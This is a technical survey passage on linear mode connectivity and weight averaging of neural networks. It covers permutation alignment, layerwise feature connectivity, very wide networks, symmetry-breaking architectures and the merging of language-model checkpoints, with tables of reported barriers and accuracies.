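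The allowed matrices can only rotate and scale the head's coordinates in separate pairs. For a head with 64 coordinates, this reduces the number of free values from 4,096 to 64. The restriction doesn't apply to the matrices that determine what the head passes on. Tran and colleagues built an alignment method on this analysis and found that whether two transformers can be connected depends strongly on the position encoding. An alignment method for one kind of transformer may therefore change what another computes, or miss some of its equivalent forms.

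Mixture-of-experts models add another level of ordering. Each layer has several feed-forward networks, called experts, instead of one, and a small router sets how much each expert contributes. Reordering the experts doesn't change the layer's output if the router's scores are reordered to match. Each expert also has its own hidden units to put in order. With eight experts in a layer, there are 40,320 ways to pair that layer's experts between two models, even before matching the units within them. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) extends the study of linear connectivity to these models.

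### Models with billions of weights

By June 2026, alignment had reached models with about 7 billion weights. In *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, Li and Shen (2026) allow transformations within attention heads as well as rotations and reorderings. They also transform both endpoints instead of keeping one fixed, which lowered the barrier for a mid-sized vision transformer from 1.05 to 0.82. They prove that transforming both endpoints is always equivalent to transforming one alone, so the improvement must come from easier optimisation, not extra freedom.

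They used publicly available models. The table shows barriers in loss, measured above the mean of the endpoints.

| Pair | Difference in training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Large | with or without pretraining on ImageNet-21k | 6.47 | 0.66 |
| Pythia, 160 million weights | original or deduplicated text | 6.28 | 0.18 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion weights | original or deduplicated text | 3.74 | 0.18 |
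| LLaMA-type model, 1.8 billion weights | educational web pages or a mixed collection | 7.50 | 0.55 |
| OLMo, 7 billion weights | not described | 8.10 | 1.53 |

Li and Shen describe all these pairs as independently trained, but they do not say whether the two Pythia models in a pair began with different random weights. The high barriers before alignment don't show that the starting weights differed, because networks that share only their initial weights usually have high barriers too. So the Pythia results are less certain evidence about separate starts than those of Theus and colleagues.

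Weight matching alone hardly helped. The barrier was still 6.48 for ViT-Large and 6.04 for the 160-million-weight Pythia pair, and it rose from 4.99 to 5.65 for a 410-million-weight Pythia pair. Nearly all of the improvement came from gradient descent on the loss of models between the endpoints.

Even after alignment, the networks in the middle are worse than the endpoints. The two ViT-Large models score 85.8% and 83.0% on ImageNet, and the lowest accuracy on the line between them is 69.4%, compared with about 0.1% without alignment. The remaining drop is still too large to count as linear mode connectivity by the usual 2-point standard.

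The small barriers for the language models also hide a larger bump. For the largest Pythia pair, perplexity on the WikiText test set changes along the line as follows:

| α | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 13.2 | 9.7 | 15.7 | 9.8 | 13.0 |

The midpoint's loss is 0.18 higher than the endpoints' and 0.48 higher than that of the network at α = 0.1. The loss probably dips near the ends because Li and Shen learned the transformations on WikiText's training text. The transformations can't change the endpoints, but their millions of adjustable values can adapt the networks in between to that kind of text.

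Tests on other tasks support this interpretation. The table shows the accuracy of the 1-billion-weight Pythia models on three sets of questions that were not used in the alignment.

| | PIQA (everyday physics) | SciQ (science) | ARC-Easy (school science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.0% | 83.9% | 56.7% |
| Interpolated, no alignment | 54.4% | 35.5% | 29.1% |
| Interpolated, aligned | 56.4% | 64.4% | 37.2% |

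PIQA questions have two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. Li and Shen acknowledge that a low barrier on WikiText does not mean the interpolated model keeps its other abilities, and suggest that aligning on more text might help. So far, their results show that alignment can remove most of the loss barrier between large transformers on one kind of text, but not that it can merge those transformers into a generally useful model.

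### Accuracy peaks near the ends of an aligned path

Most work on alignment focuses on the midpoint, where the barrier is usually highest. Kiss and colleagues reported in 2026 that moving a short way from one aligned network towards another slightly improves accuracy. They call the effect BUMP, for "brief unexpected mid-interpolation peak", although the peaks occur near both ends of the path and accuracy falls towards the midpoint.

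At each of several widths, 100 ResNet-20s were trained from different random seeds, with no shared training, then grouped into 50 pairs and aligned by weight matching. The table shows the average change in CIFAR-10 accuracy at a fixed point near each end of the line between the paired networks. These points were chosen using the training images.

| Width relative to standard | Aligned | Not aligned |
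|---|---|---|
| 4 times | +0.05 points | −0.04 points |
| 8 times | +0.12 points | −0.04 points |
| 16 times | +0.18 points | −0.07 points |

At 16 times the standard width, that point was a tenth of the way along the path. A gain of 0.18 points is only 18 more correct answers out of 10,000, but as an average over 100 cases it is well beyond what chance would explain. Aligned networks on CIFAR-100 gained 0.32 points. Less accurate networks gained more, reaching 0.73 points at epoch 60 of 250 and about 1.5 points after 95% of the weights were removed.

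The benefit depends on moving towards another trained network, not just on disturbing the weights. When Kiss and colleagues moved a trained network the same distance in a random direction, accuracy fell by only 0.002 points. It fell by 0.08 points when they kept the size of each weight's change but randomized its sign.

However, the interpolated network does not seem to copy the farther endpoint's answers. It correctly classified about 60 test images that the nearer endpoint got wrong, and misclassified about 40 that the nearer endpoint got right. The farther endpoint classified 41 of the corrected images correctly, and an unrelated third network classified 39 correctly. Kiss and colleagues suggest that the farther endpoint's weights provide a direction that sharpens the nearer endpoint's decisions, but they have not identified the mechanism.

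Two accuracy peaks with a dip between them do not fit the quadratic bowl that explains many model soups. In such a bowl, the loss along the line between two equally good endpoints has a single minimum, at the midpoint. Accuracy doesn't follow loss exactly, but the pattern suggests that aligned networks can be close enough to benefit from a little averaging without lying in the same quadratic bowl.

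Averaging outputs still works better than averaging weights here. In a separate comparison at 16 times the standard width, the endpoints scored about 95.0%, the best interpolated network 95.2% and an ensemble of the endpoints 95.8%. Combining the outputs of an interpolated network and an endpoint gave 95.85%, just above the ensemble of the endpoints, which also requires running two networks.

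## Connection without reordering: width, layer outputs and broken symmetry

Weight matching connects networks from separate starts by making their weights more alike, but an average can sometimes be accurate without this step. Researchers have accurately averaged some very wide networks with the hidden units in their original order, even though the weights had little in common, and have built architectures in which each hidden unit tends to play the same role in every run. The outputs of the hidden layers help explain both results.

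### What the layers of an interpolated network output

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity*, compared the layers of interpolated networks with the same layers in the endpoints. When the endpoints were linearly connected, nearly every layer in between gave roughly the weighted average of the endpoints' outputs. If f_ℓ(θ) is the output of layer ℓ in a network with weights θ, then

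f_ℓ((1 − α)θ₁ + αθ₂) ≈ (1 − α)f_ℓ(θ₁) + αf_ℓ(θ₂)

They call this layerwise linear feature connectivity. The definition allows the two sides of the equation to differ by a positive scale factor, which was usually close to 1. The property held for copies that split after a few epochs of shared training, and for separately started networks after reordering. The endpoints' outputs differed clearly, so the equation did not hold merely because both networks computed the same thing. For separately started networks without reordering, the two sides were much further apart.

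If the property holds in the last layer, the interpolated network chooses the same labels as an ensemble that averages the endpoints' scores. When both endpoints classify an image correctly, the correct label has the highest score in each, and therefore in the average. The interpolated network can misclassify an image only if at least one endpoint does, so if neither endpoint's error exceeds ε, the interpolated network's error is at most 2ε. Endpoint errors of 8% give a bound of 16%, but in practice ensembles are usually more accurate than their members, so the interpolated network should do much better than the bound.

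Zhou and colleagues identify two conditions that together produce the property. The first concerns ReLU, which must give the same result whether the averaging comes before or after it:

ReLU((1 − α)z₁ + αz₂) = (1 − α)ReLU(z₁) + αReLU(z₂)

Here z₁ and z₂ are the values entering ReLU in the two networks. The equation holds for any unit where they have the same sign. It fails if they are 2 and −1, because at the midpoint the left side is 0.5 and the right side is 1.

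The second condition concerns the weights. Let W₁ and W₂ be the two networks' weight matrices for one layer, and h₁ and h₂ the signals that enter that layer. If the previous layer of the midpoint network outputs the average of h₁ and h₂, the next step is

½(W₁ + W₂) × ½(h₁ + h₂) = ¼(W₁h₁ + W₂h₂ + W₁h₂ + W₂h₁)

The first two terms are the networks' own computations. The other two are cross terms, which combine one network's weights with the other's signals. The condition, called commutativity, is that the cross terms add up to the same total as the networks' own terms:

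W₁h₂ + W₂h₁ = W₁h₁ + W₂h₂

The result is then ½(W₁h₁ + W₂h₂), the average of the two computations. If the ReLU condition holds too, the next layer also receives an average, and the same argument applies layer by layer to the end of the network.

Commutativity is equivalent to (W₁ − W₂)(h₁ − h₂) = 0. This helps explain why reordering works, since weight matching makes the first factor small and activation matching makes the second small. In the connected pairs, commutativity held closely even where the weights and activations differed substantially.

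### When the cross terms vanish

The cross terms are also harmless if they are zero. Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, call this reciprocal orthogonality:

W₁h₂ = 0 and W₂h₁ = 0

Reciprocal orthogonality requires each network's weights to have no effect on the other's signals. Two identical networks satisfy commutativity but not reciprocal orthogonality, because W₁h₂ equals W₁h₁, the network's own computation.

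The outputs of the interpolated network follow from this condition one layer at a time. The first layer has no cross terms, because both networks receive the same input. Now suppose layer ℓ − 1 outputs (1 − α)^(ℓ−1) h₁ + α^(ℓ−1) h₂. Multiplying by the interpolated weights, (1 − α)W₁ + αW₂, and dropping the cross terms gives

(1 − α)^ℓ W₁h₁ + α^ℓ W₂h₂

If ReLU acts on the two parts separately, as in the first condition above, layer ℓ outputs

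(1 − α)^ℓ f_ℓ(θ₁) + α^ℓ f_ℓ(θ₂)

Ito and colleagues call this layerwise exponentially weighted connectivity. The derivation leaves out biases, the constants that many layers add to their outputs.

At the midpoint of a three-layer network, the final scores are one eighth of the sum of the endpoints' scores. Suppose one endpoint gives two labels scores of 6 and 2, and the other gives them 2 and 4. The midpoint's scores are 1 and 0.75, while an ensemble that averages the endpoints' scores gives 4 and 3. Both choose the first label, but the midpoint gives it a probability of 56% and the ensemble 73%. Multiplying the midpoint's scores by an inverse temperature of γ = 4 removes the difference. Away from the midpoint, one endpoint soon dominates, and at α = 0.25 the first network's scores count 27 times as much as the second's.

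Spare hidden units can make the cross terms vanish. The two-unit ReLU network with input weights (1, −1) and output weights (1, −1) computes x, but averaging it with its swapped copy gives an output of zero. Suppose instead that both networks have four units and use different ones:

| Network | Input weights | Output weights |
|---|---|---|
| First | (1, −1, 0, 0) | (1, −1, 0, 0) |
| Second | (0, 0, 1, −1) | (0, 0, 1, −1) |
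| Midpoint | (½, −½, ½, −½) | (½, −½, ½, −½) |

The midpoint network contains both networks side by side at reduced strength. Each pair of units contributes x/4, so the output is x/2, as the rule predicts for two layers, ¼(x + x). Doubling the output restores the correct answer.

### Averaging very wide networks in their original order

Ito and colleagues trained networks from different random seeds at 16 or 32 times the standard width and averaged their weights. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy at the midpoint fell below accuracy at the endpoints, as a mean and standard deviation over three merges. Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing in ten classes. The fully connected networks had 8,192 units in each hidden layer.

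| Network and dataset | Width | Original order | After weight matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 16 times | 0.5 ± 0.2 | 0.0 ± 0.1 |
| Fully connected, Fashion-MNIST | 16 times | 2.5 ± 0.7 | 4.9 ± 4.4 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 16 times | 1.3 ± 1.6 | 7.0 ± 3.7 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 32 times | 2.7 ± 1.5 | 5.1 ± 2.9 |

These barriers are far below the usual ones for separate starts, although two of the four in the original order still miss the 2-point standard. Weight matching seems to do harm in this table, but three merges with such large spreads aren't enough to establish that. Elsewhere in the paper, Ito and colleagues report that reordering tended to lower the barrier regardless of width, which doesn't fit three of these four rows. The training recipe probably matters too, since Ainsworth and colleagues found no barrier between aligned ResNet-20s of the same width with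 layer normalisation, whereas the networks here used batch normalisation.

If the layer rule held exactly, the midpoint would match an ensemble of the two networks, which should be more accurate than either. The midpoints were slightly less accurate than the endpoints, so the rule is only an approximation, even at these widths.

Unless the scores were rescaled, the loss at the midpoint stayed above that of the endpoints even when accuracy had recovered. Ito and colleagues therefore chose γ on 20% of the test images and measured the loss on the rest, which reduced the loss barriers in the original order to between 0.01 and 0.09. The signals shrank from layer to layer in the fully connected networks, as the rule predicts, but not in VGG-11 and ResNet-20, presumably because batch normalisation restored their strength.

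The researchers also put the hidden units of both networks in random order before averaging. When the networks were wide enough, accuracy stayed high and the choice of order hardly affected the calibrated loss. We should expect this, because networks with separate random starts already have their hidden units in arbitrary order. The test mainly rules out that the wide networks happened to be aligned from the beginning.

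### Why width and weight decay matter

Most units in a wide network can be nearly inactive. Ito and colleagues measured the typical size of the value entering each ReLU and found that most were close to zero, with a small minority of units carrying the signal. As width grew, the share of inactive units rose and the active units of two networks overlapped less. For example, if each network has 100 active units in random positions, about 20 positions would coincide on average in a layer of 512 units, but only about one in a layer of 8,192.

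Little overlap also helps with the ReLU condition, because if only one network is active at a given unit, adding before ReLU gives the same result as adding after it. Even for two long vectors of independent Gaussian noise, the two results have a cosine similarity of about 0.93. The wide networks exceeded this figure, so high dimension alone doesn't explain their agreement.

Ito and colleagues attribute the idle units to low-rank weight matrices, which make a layer's outputs vary in few independent directions. They cite earlier findings that both width and weight decay encourage low rank relative to layer size. To test the link, they reduced weight decay from 0.003 to 0.0001. Large barriers then appeared for VGG-11 and ResNet-20, the layer rule stopped holding in the deeper layers, and both of its conditions failed. The experiment shows that width alone is not enough. It is weaker evidence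 about low rank, because reducing weight decay also changes other things, and a matrix can have low rank without leaving any unit idle.

Wide networks might instead stay accurate because their loss is flat in every direction. Moving one network's weights in a random direction, by the distance between the two endpoints, barely hurt its performance. But flatness would not explain why the signals shrink with depth, or why the midpoint has a high loss until its scores are rescaled.

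The evidence comes from small image datasets and relatively simple networks. Wider networks also had lower barriers on CIFAR-100, but Ito and colleagues did not test larger images or text. Such extreme width is a lot to require just to combine two small classifiers. The result also depends on the optimiser. With Sophia, which also uses estimates of the loss's curvature, the networks were more accurate but had clear barriers on every dataset except MNIST, although the researchers did not retune the settings for it.

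### Reordering to keep two computations apart

Extreme width makes it unlikely that the active units of two networks will collide by chance. Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai (2026), in *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, showed that a search for a suitable order can do the same job with less width. For each hidden layer, they look for the order P of the second network's units that minimises

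‖W₁Ph₂‖² + ‖W₂Pᵀh₁‖²

averaged over a sample of inputs. Here h₁ and h₂ are the outputs of that layer, and W₁ and W₂ are the weights of the next one. The two terms are the sizes of the cross terms. In the four-unit example, suppose the second network used the first two units in swapped order. Weight matching would swap them back, while this method would move them to the two unused positions.

Each layer is a separate problem, because reordering the next layer's units doesn't change the size of the cross terms. Finding the best order for a wide layer is still too hard to do exactly, so the method works by successive approximation:

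1. Start from the original order, but allow blends of several orders, so that a unit can be partly in one position and partly in another.
2. Compute how the cross terms would change with each possible assignment, and find the order that promises the largest reduction.
3. Move towards that order by the amount that reduces the cross terms most.
4. Repeat until progress stops, then choose between the real order nearest to the final blend and the best one found along the way.

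The main version needs the signals from 1% of the training images, without labels. A second version uses only the weights, treating ReLU as if it left its input unchanged. The table shows the main version's midpoint accuracy, averaged over three pairs of networks trained from different random seeds.

| Network and dataset | Width | Endpoints | Original order | Weight matching | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
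| Fully connected, MNIST | standard | 97.6% | 93.4% | 97.6% | 97.1% |
| Fully connected, Fashion-MNIST | standard | 87.9% | 72.5% | 82.9% | 85.1% |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | standard | 86.7% | 60.9% | 80.4% | 87.0% |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-100 | 2 times | 65.6% | 37.9% | 54.2% | 64.6% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 16 times | 91.9% | 82.8% | 85.3% | 92.0% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-100 | 32 times | 74.5% | 61.4% | 61.4% | 73.2% |

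The VGG-11 result on CIFAR-10 is the most striking because it needs no extra width, while the ResNets were still very wide. The weights-only version did about as well on the fully connected networks and VGG-11, but was 2.5 to 3 points worse on the ResNets. All the networks used the same strong weight decay as in the earlier study, so the method may depend on training that leaves many units idle.

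If the two networks' computations stay separate, their weights can also be added instead of averaged. At θ₁ + θ₂, which lies off the linear path, every factor in the layer rule is 1, so the scores are the sum of the endpoints' scores and need no rescaling. For VGG-11 on CIFAR-10, the calibrated loss stayed low throughout the triangle whose corners are the two networks and their sum.

Ito and colleagues used addition to combine networks trained on different data. In one test, two ResNet-20s had each learned a different five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Both used the same five outputs, so the first output stood for aeroplanes in one network and dogs in the other. On images of all ten classes, the combined network chose the correct output 83.3% of the time, compared with 79.5% for an ensemble. In the other two tests, it was slightly less accurate than the ensemble. Weight matching did worse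 than plain averaging in all three tests, as expected if networks trained on different data have few matching units to align.

### Averaging one layer at a time

When the cross terms do not vanish, averaging more layers may do more damage. Adilova, Andriushchenko and colleagues tested this in *Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) by replacing the weights of only one layer in one endpoint with that layer's average across the two networks. They compared the resulting loss with the mean loss of the endpoints.

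For ResNet18s on CIFAR-10, averaging any single layer produced no barrier, although averaging the whole network did. This held when the endpoints had different initial weights, when they saw the same data in a different order, and when they trained on different data with either similar or very unequal mixes of classes. The researchers removed batch normalisation from these networks, so outdated statistics can't have affected the comparison.

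They then averaged groups of layers, starting from the input or the output and adding one layer at a time. The barrier appeared when the group reached the middle layers. Averaging only the layers near the input, or only those near the output, did much less harm. VGG-11 showed a similar pattern. But with a low learning rate and different initial weights, the layers near the input were not connected either.

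Some layers in small language models were exceptions. In a 12-layer GPT-like model, averaging the weights of most single layers caused no barrier, but averaging those of the last layer did when it shared its weights with the first. This barrier was as large as the one from averaging the whole network, perhaps because changing the shared weights alters both ends of the model at once. Smaller Pythia models also had sizeable barriers in the last layer, even though they do not share these weights.

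Mismatches between two networks' weights can compound across layers, but averaging a single layer isn't automatically safe. In the two-weight network with output uvx, both (4, ¼) and (¼, 4) multiply the input by 1. Starting from (4, ¼), averaging only u with the other network's changes the multiplier to 0.53. Averaging only v changes it to 8.5, which is worse than the 4.5 from averaging both. Adilova and colleagues found the same imbalance in their own two-weight example. The absence of single-layer barriers in trained ResNets therefore does not follow from the architecture.

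### Giving hidden units fixed roles

Another approach makes hidden units non-interchangeable before training starts. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (Lim, Putterman and colleagues, 2024) describes networks in which some of each unit's incoming weights are fixed at random constants that are the same in every run. The other weights start from new random values in each run and train as usual. If every unit has a different pattern of constants, reordering the units changes what the network computes. Two such networks can have a low barrier between them without alignment. Because they share the constant weights, their starting points are not entirely separate.

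Removing the symmetry in this formal sense does not always remove the barrier. In *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026) explain this through what they call neuron identifiability, the tendency of a given unit to learn the same feature in every run. Real inputs vary in far fewer directions than they have coordinates, so two units with different connections can often compute the same thing. Suppose one unit receives only the first pixel of an image and another only the second, and the second pixel is always one-tenth as bright as the first. The second unit can compute the same output as the first by using a weight ten times as large.

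The asymmetry therefore makes some roles expensive for a unit without ruling them out. Training tends to favour small weights, partly because of weight decay, so it should settle on the same assignment in every run if the alternatives cost enough. When the constant weights are much larger than the trained part, swapping the roles of units i and j raises the total squared size of the trained weights by about

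(2/μ)‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖²

Here vᵢ is the component of unit i's constant weights along the directions in which the data vary, and μ is the fraction of weights that are trainable. If two units differ only in directions in which the data do not vary, swapping them does not increase the loss.

With many units and few data directions, some of the vᵢ must lie close together. For m units, data that vary in k dimensions and random constants of typical size s, Bürgin and colleagues show that the smallest gap is at least of the order of

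s√k × m^(−2/k)

They tested the effect of k with artificial data and networks of 64 hidden units. The second column gives the formula's value for s = 1, without its unknown constant factor, and the third gives the drop in training accuracy from the endpoints to the midpoint, averaged over two pairs.

| Dimensions in which the data vary | Predicted gap | Drop in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | 46.4 points |
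| 8 | 1.0 | 15.7 points |
| 32 | 4.4 | 6.1 points |

The architecture was equally asymmetric in all three cases, so the difference came from the data. Two pairs are a small sample, but the order matches the theory and the effect is large.

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, Bürgin and colleagues varied the size of the constants. Setting them all to zero still breaks the symmetry in theory, because each unit lacks a different set of connections. But the barriers stayed high, and reordering reduced them about as well as in ordinary networks. With large constants, pairs of fully connected networks were linearly connected without reordering, and pairs of ResNets were to some extent. As the constants grew, the original order also came close to the best order that activation matching could find, while random orders remained much worse. This is direct evidence that units in the same position had similar roles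 in both runs.

Missing connections alone can make the endpoints linearly connected if units can't get the same information from other coordinates. In another test, the only information in a 20-coordinate input was two random numbers, each copied into between one and ten coordinates. Each hidden unit had trainable connections to about 15% of the coordinates, and its other weights were zero. With one copy of each number, the endpoints were linearly connected, but with ten copies the barrier was high. A unit has a 15% chance of receiving a number that appears once and an 80% chance of receiving at least one of ten copies, so most units can take most roles when there are ten.

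Large constants also keep most units from switching between active and inactive along the line. Bürgin and colleagues prove a bound for ReLU layers with normally distributed inputs. If the trained part of every unit's weights is at most β times as large as the constant part, the difference between the layer's output and the weighted average of the endpoints' outputs grows no faster than β^1.5, so dividing β by four divides the bound by eight. When β is small, the layer nearly has the property that Zhou and colleagues observed in connected networks.

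However, a network with a small trained part can learn less. When the constants dominate, a two-layer network stays close to one with random, untrained features, and Bürgin and colleagues prove that it cannot approximate certain functions well. Larger constants can therefore lower the barrier by limiting what the endpoints learn.

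## Language models: separate pretraining runs and shared checkpoints

Averaging the weights of language models works under much the same conditions as averaging those of image classifiers. It fails for models pretrained separately and usually works for models that branch from one pretrained checkpoint, though long further training may undo the benefit of the shared checkpoint.

### Soups of separately pretrained and further pretrained models

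*Pre-training under infinite compute* tested soups in both settings. For the separate pretraining runs, the researchers trained small language models from different random initial weights on 200 million tokens (word fragments) of web text, in different orders. The table below gives accuracy on three sets of multiple-choice questions. The ensembles in it used models with 300 million weights, and the soups probably did too.

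| | ARC-Easy | PIQA | SciQ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | about 25% | 50% | 25% | about 33% |
| One model | 44.4% | 63.0% | 68.1% | 58.5% |
| Ensemble of two | 46.7% | 63.9% | 70.7% | 60.4% |
| Ensemble of four | 48.4% | 65.9% | 73.1% | 62.5% |
| Soup of two | 26.6% | 54.8% | 24.7% | 35.4% |
| Soup of four | 25.0% | 55.3% | 23.9% | 34.7% |

Combining the models in an ensemble improved their answers, but averaging their weights kept almost none of that benefit. To get most of it into a single model, the researchers had to train a new one, partly on text that an ensemble of eight had generated. The new model was the same size as one member of the ensemble and kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement in loss.

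The second setting used up to eight copies of Llama 3.2, a pretrained model with 3 billion weights. Each copy was trained for four passes over 4 billion tokens of mathematical web pages. The table gives average accuracy on three sets of mathematics questions, on which the original Llama scored 24.3%.

| Copies | Ensemble | Soup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.8% | 35.8% |
| 2 | 38.8% | 38.9% |
| 4 | 40.4% | 41.0% |
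| 8 | 40.6% | 41.3% |

The soup scored 5.5 points higher than a single copy. Its lead over the ensemble was much smaller, and nearly all of that lead came from one of the three question sets. The soup of eight also beat the 39.2% scored by a copy trained on the full collection of 73 billion tokens. It used far less data but more compute, because its eight copies each made four passes over 4 billion tokens, processing 128 billion tokens in total.

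The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of starting from the same pretrained model, because the Llama copies were also ten times larger than the small models and had a learning rate a hundred times lower. The lower learning rate would keep the copies closer together. The result does agree with the more controlled experiments on image classifiers.

### The barrier between two pretraining seeds

Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, trained eight GPT-2 models with 124 million weights on 2.5 billion tokens, using a different seed for each, and measured the barrier between all 28 pairs by interpolating their weights. The average barrier was 4.93 nats, the unit of cross-entropy used throughout, which is close to what Theus and colleagues found for GPT-2 models before alignment. The endpoints had losses of about 3.2, and the loss between them peaked at about 8.1. A model that gave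 every token in GPT-2's vocabulary the same probability would have a loss of 10.8.

Much of this barrier seems to come from differences in how the two networks arrange what they have learned. Internal signals from the same layer in two runs scored between 0.88 and 0.99 on a similarity measure that ignores rotations, where 1 means identical. When Speck and Shepard compared the signals one coordinate at a time, the similarity was close to zero. This fits the earlier finding that rotating one transformer to match another removes most of the barrier.

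In the main experiment, each pair of runs was identical until step 200 of 9,536, about 2% of the way through training. At that step, the researchers replaced one of the 256 text sequences in one run's batch. Both runs saw the same data afterwards. The final barrier averaged 0.148 nats, and it was about the same whether the replacement was a passage about a real person, a passage about an invented person or random characters.

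The paired runs ended 235 apart in weight space, which is 44% of the distance between runs with different seeds, but their barrier was only 3% as high. In *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, Song and Zheng (2026) explain the value of a shared start partly by distance. They use an upper bound on the midpoint's extra loss that grows with the square of the distance between the endpoints. If real barriers grew at that rate, 44% of the distance would give 19% of the barrier, or 0.96 nats. The measured barrier was much lower, so a shared start must also affect the directions in which the runs differ.

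Speck and Shepard conclude that the changed sequence moved the model within its basin. This reading is generous, because a rise of 0.148 nats increases perplexity by 16% and an average of the two runs would be worse than either. The disturbance was also milder than in instability analysis, because the data order stayed the same. The experiment therefore doesn't show that sharing the first 2% of pretraining would be enough to keep ordinary separate branches in the same basin.

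### Branching during mid-training

Mid-training is a stage between general pretraining and fine-tuning in which developers train a model on better or more specialised data. Huang and colleagues found that a model eventually stopped improving during a single mid-training run, and tested whether it would be better to divide the compute among several branches. Their method, Trajectory Soup, averages the best checkpoints within each branch, then averages the results across branches.

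Five branches started from the same checkpoint of Ling-3.0-Tiny, a mixture-of-experts model with 7.9 billion weights that had already processed 30 trillion tokens. Each branch trained on the same data for up to 600 billion more tokens. One kept the standard recipe, and each of the others changed either the data order, the learning rate and batch size together, the learning-rate schedule, or an optimiser setting. All five stayed within the permitted 1% of the standard run's training loss, so the results don't show what happens when a weight average includes a branch outside that limit.

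To compare the models at equal compute, the researchers split the token budget of one long run among the branches. For example, three branches of 200 billion tokens each would replace one run of 600 billion. The table shows average scores over many benchmarks, before and after every model received the same fine-tuning. The averages before and after fine-tuning use different benchmarks.

| Method | After mid-training | After fine-tuning |
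|---|---|---|
| Average of checkpoints from one run | 68.55 | 61.11 |
| Average of the branches' final checkpoints, equal compute | 68.43 | 61.05 |
| Trajectory Soup, equal compute | 68.72 | 61.39 |
| Trajectory Soup, full-length branches | 68.96 | 61.52 |

At equal compute, Trajectory Soup's gain over averaging within one run was 0.17 points after mid-training and 0.28 after fine-tuning. On a smaller model, it was 0.09. All three gains are positive but small, and the paper gives no error bars for them. Each row reports the best configuration tested, and Trajectory Soup has more settings to choose from than averaging within one run.

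Most of the improvement over an unaveraged checkpoint came from averaging within a run. A curve that Huang and colleagues fitted to the unaveraged checkpoints predicts a score of 66.9 at 600 billion tokens, about 1.6 points below the single-run average. The standard branch kept its learning rate constant after warm-up, so its individual checkpoints were probably noisy. Lowering the learning rate at the end might have produced part of the same gain.

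In another test, averaging 12 checkpoints from two branches gave a better model than averaging 12 from either branch alone. The number of checkpoints can't explain this difference, but the number of training tokens might, because the two branches together had processed twice as many as one.

Comparing pairs of branches is more informative about interpolation. For each of the ten pairs, the researchers measured the angle between the main directions in which the branches had moved, and how much higher the weight-averaged model scored than the mean of the two branches' scores. The pairs that had moved in the most different directions gained the most, with a rank correlation of −0.94 between similarity and gain. Wortsman and colleagues found the same tendency in fine-tuned CLIP models. The ten pairs are not independent, since they come from only five branches. Because all the branches had passed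 the check on training loss, the result supports choosing diverse branches only when they are already compatible.

The 7-billion-weight version of OLMo 2, an open language model from late 2024, had been made with a simpler form of this method. Its last stage of pretraining was run three times from one checkpoint, with 50 billion tokens in a different order each time, and the released model is the average of the three results.

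Plain averaging seems well suited to checkpoints from a single run. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) compared ways of merging 25 checkpoints from one run that taught a model to handle longer texts. Plain averages worked better than TIES and DARE, two methods for merging models that have learned different tasks. TIES discards small weight changes and resolves conflicts over whether a weight should rise or fall, while DARE discards changes at random and enlarges the rest. The paper suggests that discarding changes removes some of the progress that checkpoints from one run share.

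### When further training goes too far

Song and Zheng call a shared pretrained start the most important condition for linear mode connectivity in large language models. Wang (2026), in *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, looked for the limits of this condition by interpolating between public base models and models derived from them. Some of the derived models were instruction-tuned, meaning fine-tuned to follow requests. Two others, Qwen2.5-Coder and Qwen2.5-Math, had gone through long further pretraining on code or mathematics.

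For each derived model, the table shows the cosine similarity between its weights and those of its base (1 means the same direction), the size of the change relative to the base weights, and the largest rise in loss along the path. Wang measured the loss on a small sample of WikiText and calculated the rise relative to the derived model's loss.

| Derived model | Cosine with base | Relative change | Largest rise in loss |
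|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | above 0.999 | 0.006 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | above 0.999 | 0.015 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | above 0.999 | 0.045 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, instruction-tuned | 0.990 to 0.995 | 0.156 | 2.68 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 0.70 | 0.36 | 6.73 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.53 | 0.47 | 7.75 |

For the first three models, and for an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss fell steadily along the path from the derived model to the base, by 0.04 to 0.09 nats in total. Any barrier on those paths must be smaller than that drop. Instruction tuning had barely changed these models' weights, so this is the easiest case for interpolation.

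The large values in the last three rows are not barriers in the usual sense. For Llama-3.2-1B, the loss rose from 3.22 at the instruction-tuned end to 5.91 at the other end, with no peak between them. Song and Zheng measure a barrier from the worse endpoint, which would give zero here, while Frankle and colleagues measure it from the mean of the endpoints, which would give 1.3.

The far end of these paths also can't be the intact base model. The base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B had a slightly lower loss than its instruction-tuned version. If the same base model's loss were 6.73 nats higher than the Coder model's, the Coder model's loss would be negative, which is impossible. Wang probably interpolated only the transformer blocks and kept the derived model's input and output layers, so the far end would combine parts of two models.

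The results still suggest that the Coder model has moved a long way from its base. When Wang moved one block of the Coder model at a time towards the base and left the rest unchanged, the loss rose by more than 0.1 nats for 27 of the 28 blocks, and by 9.09 nats for the first block. The same test on the four connected models never raised the loss by more than 0.0062 nats. A high barrier between the complete Coder and base models therefore seems likely, but its height is unknown.

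Reordered hidden units are unlikely to be the main cause. When Wang shuffled the units in one block of a Qwen base model, its cosine similarity with the instruction-tuned version fell from about 1 to 0.002. The Coder model's similarity is much higher, at 0.70, so most of its units are probably still in their original positions.

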